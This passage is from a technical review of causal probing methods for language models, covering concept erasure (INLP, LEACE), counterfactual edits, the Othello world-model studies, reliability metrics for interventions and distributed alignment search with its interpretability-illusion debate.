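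In the example from the previous section, h = y(1, 0) + z(1, 1), two rounds of INLP erase both y and z, although z is independent of y. The first probe finds the direction (1, −1), and projecting it out leaves (z + y/2)(1, 1). This still contains some of y, and a second probe predicts the sign of y correctly about 57% of the time. The second round removes (1, 1), which leaves nothing because the activation has only two dimensions.

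### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They reasoned that erasing a property BERT uses should make its predictions worse. They erased six properties, one at a time, from the last layer's activations, which feed directly into word prediction. The words to be predicted were visible in the input, so the unedited model was right 94% of the time.

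Almost any damage to an activation lowers accuracy, so they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. If that hurts as much as the targeted removal, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The results, in per cent apart from the count of directions, were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
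|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not track a property's importance to the task. Its rank correlation with word accuracy after erasure was 0.09 (p = 0.87). A correlation across only six properties can't establish much, and the damage exactly follows the number of directions removed, so the properties are hard to compare. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank them for much the same reason.

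Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can read information the model doesn't use. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information from the last layer did not harm BERT's word predictions when the words were visible. With the words masked, erasing it lowered accuracy by about a point, and erasing it from middle layers also did some damage. BERT may use the information earlier and leave it in the residual stream.

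In another control, the experimenters restored the correct labels as an extra vector alongside the erased activation and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed much other information. They call this a test of selectivity, but the term means something different in Hewitt and Liang's score.

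With the words masked, erasing part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to put words like "rotate" where "and" belonged. General damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but we would expect it if BERT uses part of speech to predict where a function word belongs.

### LEACE and smaller erasures

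INLP removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class, so a method only needs to make those averages equal. The "if" part has a short proof. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. If all classes share one average activation, the predictor therefore does no better than always guessing its output at that activation.

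Erasure therefore only has to make the class averages equal. The method LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest possible change to the activations, in mean squared distance, among all linear maps with a constant added:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P then projects them onto the subspace that covaries with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

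On h = y(1, 0) + z(1, 1), with z's standard deviation of 3, the formula works out as

$$r(h) = h - (h_1 - h_2)\,(1,0) = z\,(1,1)$$

LEACE reads y along (1, −1), the best direction for reading it, and subtracts it along (1, 0), the direction in which the network wrote it. This preserves all of z, and the average squared change is 1, compared with 19 for INLP. Mean projection, an intermediate method, deletes the direction between the class averages. Here it leaves (0, z), with an average squared change of 10. A later layer that reads z from the first coordinate could no longer do so.

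Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran amnesic probing with all three methods. These are the percentages of words BERT still predicted correctly, with the result of random removal in brackets:

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
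| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so by the method's own rule those two experiments are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. This is unsurprising, since INLP used 779 and 765 projections for them in a space of 768 dimensions. The other methods needed only one projection per label, and removing that many random directions did little damage. The conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but INLP's estimate of the effect was too large. Erasing grammatical relations causes a loss of 85 points with INLP but only 7 with LEACE.

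The erasure method also affects where a property seems to matter. *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time, using either INLP or the LEACE method. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 6. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and did the most harm at layer 11. Linear probes for part of speech, however, work best in earlier layers.

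LEACE does so little damage that researchers can apply it at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B, a Meta language model, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older method that removes the same linear information less precisely raised the error to 3.24, and a researcher with only that method would have wrongly attributed the whole increase to the loss of part of speech. LEACE's figure may also include some collateral damage, and there is no perfect erasure to compare it with.

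### Erased information can come back

LEACE guarantees only that linear predictors fail, but later layers are nonlinear. In the earlier example, where the property is whether p = q, both classes have the same average activation. LEACE therefore has nothing to remove, yet the next layer's MLP can still read the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can beat chance on AUROC when the class averages are equal.

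Elazar and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in BERT. After they erased part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. If erasing a property has no effect on the output, the network may not use the property, or may have reconstructed it from the remaining information.

Better erasure may not solve this. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable edit can hide a property from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activation could hold the property in encrypted form.

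### Erasing one property can damage another

The opposite error is more serious for anyone who takes a drop in accuracy as evidence that the network uses a property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, can put weight on a correlated feature even when the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy.

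For example, suppose the first coordinate carries the property, with values of ±1 in unclear cases and ±3 in clear ones. The second coordinate is always ±1 and carries a different feature, the only one the later layers read. The two coordinates have the same sign in every unclear case but sometimes have opposite signs in clear ones. A probe on the first coordinate alone makes no mistakes, but adding the second moves the unclear cases further from the boundary, so the max-margin probe weights both equally.

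Projecting out that probe's direction turns (h₁, h₂) into

$$\left(\tfrac{h_1-h_2}{2},\; \tfrac{h_2-h_1}{2}\right)$$

In unclear cases the second coordinate becomes 0. In the clear case (3, 1) it changes from +1 to −1, so the later layers give the wrong answer. These layers never used the property, but erasing it damages their output, and after the first round of INLP that output depends on the property.

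Kumar and colleagues looked for the same failure in trained classifiers, built mostly on the language model RoBERTa. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words. They trained each classifier only on examples that shared one value of the property, so that the property could not help it predict the label. Applying INLP should therefore not have changed accuracy. But whenever the property and the task label were correlated in the data given to INLP, the contradiction classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that all of these classifiers used the property.

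Stopping INLP early did not avoid the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier detected number words and the property to be erased was sentence length. When accuracy first dropped, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure. Removing random directions as a control would reveal damage that comes merely from deleting too many directions, but not damage to a correlated feature, because random directions have no particular tendency to overlap with that feature.

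LEACE can also alter a variable the network uses when it erases a correlated one. For example, if h = (a, b), where each coordinate is ±1 and the two are equal 90% of the time, erasing b gives (a − 0.8b, 0). LEACE has to change the first coordinate because a alone predicts b correctly 90% of the time. Erasing b will therefore affect a network that uses only a. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. This helps when the experimenter already knows which variable to protect.

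### Changing the value instead of erasing it

A counterfactual edit allows a more specific prediction. If the edit makes the activation encode "plural", the network should behave as it does with a plural subject. Random damage seldom produces that behaviour.

AlterRep is a linear edit of this kind. It starts from the directions that INLP finds, but it moves the activation to a chosen side of each probe's boundary instead of flattening it. With the directions w scaled to length 1,

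$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w$$

where $h_N$ is what INLP would have left and α sets the strength of the edit. Every INLP probe reads the property as present in h⁺ and absent in h⁻. When α is 1, the edit is a mirror image across each boundary that the activation has to cross.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, edited BERT's representation of whether a word lies inside a relative clause. They tested the edit on sentences like "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy." The missing verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the relative clause, the verb would agree with "officers" and become "are". They found the directions for this property using only past-tense sentences, in which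 verbs don't show number, so that the edit would be unlikely to change number directly.

Moving the masked word "inside" the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8%. This happened only in the middle layers, although probes could decode the property at every layer. Moving the word "outside" lowered the probability by only 2 points, because it was already low, but by up to 16 points in sentences BERT had originally got wrong. The edits had no significant effect where none was expected, for instance when both nouns had the same number, and edits along random directions did not reproduce the pattern.

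With an erasure experiment, researchers can't predict both what will change and what will stay the same. The evidence that BERT's middle layers use clause boundaries is good, though a 14-point change is well short of complete control. Ravfogel and colleagues are more cautious about the other layers, because a linear edit may fail where the network reads the property nonlinearly.

Gradient-based edits are intended for such cases. The experimenter trains a probe, often a nonlinear one, and keeps its weights fixed. Each step then adjusts the activation x to reduce the probe's error with respect to the desired value:

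$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L(p(x), \text{target})}{\partial x}$$

*What if This Modified That?* (2021) used this approach with two kinds of probe for sentence structure. Edits made using a three-layer probe for distances between words in the parse tree shifted predictions of a masked word as grammar requires. On the same sentences, edits made using a probe for depth in the tree had no consistent effect, so the outcome depends on the probe as well as the network.

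Several of these methods come from research on adversarial attacks, which looks for small changes that fool a classifier. An edit can likewise fool the probe without changing the value that later layers read.

### The Othello network

Edits based on probes worked very well in a network trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The network was given neither the board nor the rules, but after training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

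Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7%, compared with at least 25% on the random network. The experimenters then used gradient steps through the nonlinear probe to edit the network's activations so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

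This is strong evidence that the network uses the board. The rules of Othello determine the whole set of legal moves after each edit, and the network can't have memorised the answers for impossible positions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the linear probes failed because they had the wrong target. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc is black exactly when "this disc is mine" and "black is to move" are both true or both false, which has the same form as the p = q property that linear probes cannot read. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Adding a single probe direction to the activations at each layer then changed a disc's owner as effectively as the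 gradient edits had, and reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

If the researchers had stopped at the linear black-and-white probe, they would have reported that they had not found the board. The successful edits do not show which layer reads the board, because both studies edited several layers in the same run. Li and colleagues did this because later layers also use information from before the edit. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

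Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves before its activations encode the full board correctly. Editing the encoded board still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to combine the board with some shortcut.

### How reliable are the edits?

Othello's rules provide an exact standard for judging an edit. For language, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed checking the edited activation with validation probes, which play no part in making the edit. The experimenters train these probes on separate data and use them to measure two things.

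Completeness is how fully the edit changed its target. Let P̂ be the probabilities that the validation probe assigns to the property's values after the edit, P* the probabilities it should assign, and δ the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a counterfactual edit,

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^{*})$$

where P* gives probability 1 to the new value. For erasure, P* gives every value the same probability, and a factor of k/(k − 1), for k possible values, multiplies the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

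Selectivity is how far the edit left another property alone. It compares the validation probe's probabilities for that property before and after:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

Here m is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64, a little below their ordinary average of 0.7. Making no edit gives a selectivity of 1, a completeness of 0 and a reliability of 0.

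Canby and colleagues applied this to subject–verb agreement in BERT, using Wikipedia sentences of the form "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and were meant to leave alone the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". The two are correlated in ordinary text, so they trained the validation probes on a sample in which the two were independent. They trained the probes that made the edits on data with the correlation left in, as it would be in most real uses.

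They compared two erasure methods, INLP and RLACE (which finds the subspace to delete through a contest between an eraser and a classifier), with AlterRep and three gradient-based edits named after the adversarial attacks they borrow. At the strength that gave each method its best reliability, the scores in the last layer were:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
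|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The gradient-based edits scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep scored highest in layers 10 to 12. This would fit a network that stores grammatical number nonlinearly in earlier layers and more linearly near the output. Within each method, stronger edits generally increased completeness and reduced selectivity.

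Counterfactual methods do better than erasure methods, even when they use the same classifiers, as AlterRep and INLP do. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because "boys" can replace "boy", but no English noun lacks number. An activation with its number erased is therefore unlike anything in the validation probe's training data, so the probe's output may mean little.

The scoring may also underrate erasure. About 70% of the subjects were singular, so if a validation probe predicted this base rate when it found no information, even a perfect erasure would score only 0.6 for completeness. But INLP scored 0.33, so the base rate can't fully explain its low score.

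BERT's choice of verb was 98.6% accurate before editing, and edits with higher reliability also tended to lower that accuracy more. The paper presents this as evidence for its measure, which it is if BERT relies on the subject's number at that point, as seems likely in the last layer. The gradient-based edits weaken the pattern somewhat, because they lowered accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity had already fallen.

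The framework has part of the problem it measures, because a validation probe may also read a copy of the subject's number that the later layers ignore. An edit to that copy alone will then score as complete without affecting the network, while an edit to only the copy the network uses will score as a failure. Training the validation probes on separate data doesn't prevent this. Linear and nonlinear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order, which is reassuring, but both kinds could be reading the same unused copy. Selectivity covers only the properties tested, and only one was tested here.

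*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) edits the activation without a probe, moving it in whatever direction most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". In the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output weights. On Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, the method achieved higher reliability than the earlier methods tested. Such an edit is useful for steering a model, but it is poor evidence about which variables the model uses, because the direction is chosen for its effect on the output. The edit can turn "is" into "are" even at a location with no information about the subject's number.

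## Searching for the subspace that carries a variable

The edits in the previous section take their directions from a probe, so any error in the probe carries over to them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches directly for the part of an activation that, when copied from one input's run into another's, changes the output as a causal model predicts.

### How DAS works

Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at one location on a base input x and a source input x′. The edit replaces the part of the base activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of the source activation:

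$$h' = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The k columns of R are orthonormal and span the subspace. With a single column v, the edit adds (v · h_s − v · h_b)v to the base activation. For any k, the edit leaves the component perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

The network then finishes its run from h′. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(x,\,x')} \log P_R\big(H_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)\big)$$

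Here $H_{V \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the causal model's prediction, as in the formula for IIA, and $P_R$ is the probability the network assigns to that output after the swap. In the earlier example of adding three digits, the target for the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6) is 12, so training favours subspaces where the swap makes the network output 12.

The researcher must supply a causal model, pairs of inputs, a location and the size k of the subspace. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the size, using a mask that sets how much of each rotated dimension to swap.

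### How this differs from fitting a probe

A probe for V trains on the values of V and doesn't use the later layers. DAS trains on the outputs that should follow from changing V, and its gradients pass through the later layers. In the three-digit network whose output ignores its first hidden unit, a probe on that unit decodes i + j perfectly. DAS finds nothing there, because no swap on that unit changes the output.

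A probe is a rule for reading a variable's value from activations, while DAS returns a subspace without specifying which point in it stands for which value. Anyone who wants to monitor the variable still has to fit a probe to the activations within that subspace.

DAS can miss a variable that a probe reads perfectly. The earlier activation h = y(1, 0) + z(1, 1) gives an example. If the later layers use only y and read it along (1, −1), swapping along (1, −1)/√2 transfers y exactly. If they also read z from the second coordinate, that swap disturbs z whenever y differs between the two inputs. A swap along (1, 0) copies some of the source's z along with y. The correct edit adds $(y_s - y_b)(1, 0)$, which the DAS formula cannot produce with any single direction. DAS separates variables cleanly only if they occupy perpendicular parts of the activation.

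### A perfect score for a variable the network has not computed

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects w, x, y, z and decides whether (w = x) and (y = z) have the same truth value. The causal model computes the two equalities first and then compares them. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a search over groups of individual units reached 0.60. An alternative causal model, whose intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, never scored above 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.5. These scores come from the pairs used to train DAS, so they could be somewhat too high.

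The paper's other experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The intermediate variable was whether the first word entails the second. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, in layer 9. But a second rotation, trained inside the subspace DAS had found, split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace encoded the two words, and swapping it also transferred the relation between them because the words determine that relation.

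A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show whether a location holds a variable or the inputs that determine it. If the location holds "taxi" and "car" and a later layer computes the entailment, swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the entailment. The same check on the equality network stayed at chance, which is good evidence that the network had computed the equality and discarded the objects.

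### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found another way for a swap to succeed at a location the network doesn't use. Let the activation be (c, d). The coordinate c carries the variable, 0 or 1, but no later layer reads it. The coordinate d is always 0, but the later layers would react if it changed. Now swap along v = (1, 1)/√2, from a source of (1, 0) into a base of (0, 0):

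$$h' = (0,0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right)$$

The second coordinate has moved from 0 to ½, so the output changes. If the network adds 2d to its output, the change is 1, as expected from flipping the variable. Swapping along c alone gives (1, 0), and swapping along d alone gives (0, 0), neither of which changes the output. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 does change it, because the swap uses the information in c to alter d, which affects the output. DAS will favour such a direction because it is trained on the effect of the swap.

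Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using the indirect object identification task. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then names John again as he gives something away, and the model has to supply the recipient's name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads and seems to contribute little. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. These dimensions form the nullspace of the MLP's output weights and can serve as c.

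They used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in the MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and above that the model tends to favour the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
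|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP activation removed nearly half of the preference, although swapping the entire activation removed none. Removing the direction's nullspace component, which can't affect the output by itself, eliminated most of the effect of the one-direction swap. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

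### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group introduced DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their deepest objection is that linear algebra gives no reason to prefer the axes c and d to p = (c + d)/√2 and q = (c − d)/√2, which describe the same two-coordinate network. The quantity 2d, which the network adds to its output, equals √2(p − q). In ordinary runs p and q are equal and both carry the variable. The later layers read both, and the effects cancel. Swapping p without q breaks the cancellation and reveals an existing causal path, so on this view DAS has made a discovery about the network.

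Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent. But their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, and they find it implausible that all of these layers hold pairs of signals that exactly cancel. The dispute over axes has limited bearing on a probe's faithfulness. Under either description, swapping the whole activation at that location to change the variable leaves the output unchanged, so the network doesn't use the variable there in the sense relevant to faithfulness.

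Wu and colleagues also criticize the nullspace check. They use a toy network from the original paper that copies its input x, with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Makelov and colleagues treat (0, 0, 1) as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one. Removing the nullspace part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, a swap using this remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The check would therefore reject the direction that both groups consider faithful.

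That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the swap then gives 5, the full effect. Rescaling doesn't fix the check, though, because the illusory direction then keeps its full effect too. Both remainders point along (0, 2, 1), the network's output weights. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the faithful one. The check works on the two-coordinate example but fails on this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it can't show on its own whether a direction is faithful. They add that natural activations generally vary in directions the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a nullspace part.

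Their remaining objections are about the evidence. They would call the direction in the MLP a failure to find anything, because it flipped only 4.2% of answers on a task the model gets right more than 90% of the time. They also point out that a fall in preference can be meaningless. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the behaviour stays the same. GPT-2 started with a much stronger preference than that. Its odds in favour of the right name averaged about 33 to 1, and cutting the preference by 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share the signal, so three shifts of this size would flip the answer.

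A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, did produce high success rates. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to make the model return one answer from the direction's training data, and that DAS needs many training pairs and separate test pairs, like any other method with learned parameters.

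The toy example proves that a swap can succeed perfectly at an unused location, but the GPT-2 example is not a case of high IIA. Requiring high IIA over many sentences would have ruled out the MLP direction and kept the one in the residual stream. In their own run, Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 70% for the residual stream direction and 4% for the MLP direction. They also found that the signal arrives in layer 8, where IIA rose from about 11% at the layer's input to 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. Every head tested alone scored 0%, so no single head carried the signal.

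Swapping the whole activation is an easy check for the illusion. Another is whether the edited activation resembles a natural one. When d is always 0, (½, ½) does not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as dividing an activation into a subspace for each variable and an extra one for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. In the illusion, the learned subspace mixes directions from different parts of this division.

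### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

DAS looks for flat subspaces, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A researcher could apply any invertible function φ to both activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}_V(\varphi(h_b),\, \varphi(h_s))\big)$$

DAS is the case where φ is a rotation. A nonlinear φ could find variables that a rotation misses, such as the p = q property from earlier sections. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be anything, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs it. They assume that:

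- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can;
- at every layer, different inputs produce different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision.

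Such a result holds because each input produces a different activation, so φ can identify the input and write the value of V into the coordinates set aside for it. After a swap, the combined coordinates determine what the causal model would output, and φ⁻¹ can map them to an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network outputs the result. Definitions of abstraction often give each variable its own block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this specifies where the variable is as well as how it behaves. The requirement doesn't help here, because φ creates the blocks.

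This is the capacity problem already known from probing. Pimentel and colleagues also relied on distinct activations when they showed that a powerful enough probe can decode anything the sentence determines. Interventions were supposed to be safer because the edited activation has to pass through the network's own later layers. A powerful φ⁻¹ removes that safeguard by finding whatever activation makes those layers produce the desired output. Sutter and colleagues make the same comparison and note that the probing literature never settled how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

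The experiments used reversible neural networks as φ. On the equality task, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments. The nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so IIA no longer seemed to show where the network holds the equalities. On an untrained network, the most complex map still reached more than 80% IIA.

Sutter and colleagues repeated this with Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. The causal model's variable recorded whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse. Nonlinear maps aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They aligned it less accurately with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the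 task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, even with the initial random weights. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This seems to support linear encoding, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the inference formally, and IIA with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and training is not guaranteed to find it. On the equality task, IIA for the model based on the first object's identity stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. Further experiments suggest these maps were too small. On sentences containing names, the maps worked for new pairs of sentences that used the training names, but IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

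### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues suggest when there is independent reason to think the variable is linearly encoded. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known examples of causal variables with nonlinear representations in pretrained language models, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. The restriction may therefore exclude few variables in practice. But researchers have mostly used linear tools to search for nonlinear representations, so the lack of examples is only modest evidence that they are rare.

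Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the hypothesised variable. In one case, the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that need a more flexible map, but combining a rotation with a more general linear map made spurious paths more likely. The example with y and z shows why the extra flexibility might be useful, since the correct edit there is linear but can't be made with a rotation.

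The size of the network also affects IIA. The original DAS paper ran DAS on untrained networks with an input of 16 numbers. DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The paper presents this as a sign that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but that reading is generous, because the score grows with the network. Language models have large activations, so any IIA score needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network of the same size, just as a probe's accuracy does.

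*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which only one team competed at locating causal variables. That team made its gains partly by using stronger, nonlinear projections. But the private test set for the name task contained names absent from the public data, which is the check that Sutter and colleagues' maps failed.

### Wrong causal models and held-out swaps

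A wrong-model control trains DAS again for a causal model that the researcher believes to be false. If the false model also scores well, either the map is powerful enough to fit anything or the location holds more than the hypothesized variable. Lu and colleagues, whose trained transformer adds one to a binary number, report scores of at least 0.95 for all three variables they expected and chance-level scores for deliberately wrong specifications. In the BERT experiment on entailment, however, a rival model that used only the identity of the first word scored up to 0.96, which suggested that the subspace still held the words.

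These controls can rule out only the alternatives that researchers test. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for every variable means that the network and the causal model agree under all the interventions. But the paper also found that more than one algorithm can pass this test for the same network.

Testing on held-out pairs guards against overfitting, and it is most informative when those pairs differ in kind from the training pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in column-by-column arithmetic. The search used 1,024 pairs for training, another 256 for choosing between candidates, and 64 more for testing. The answer changed to exactly the predicted one in 1.6% of the test swaps for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. The scores on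 the 256 pairs were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had failed before the final test. The models may keep no separate carry at the places examined, or a thousand pairs may be too few to learn a rotation with so many parameters.

### Causal models that hold for some inputs

Many experiments end with an IIA between chance and 1. A score of 0.7 might mean that the causal model is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or that the network computes something else that often gives the same answer, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

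In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, with each part true half the time. They aligned the final result with an early location and got an IIA of about 0.78. Suppose that location carried only o₃, and the three parts were independent. A swap would then disagree with the causal model only when o₃ is false in the source and "o₁ and o₂" differs between the source and the base. This happens in 6 of 32 pairs, which gives an IIA of 0.81. A location that carries only one part of the formula can therefore score slightly higher than the early location did.

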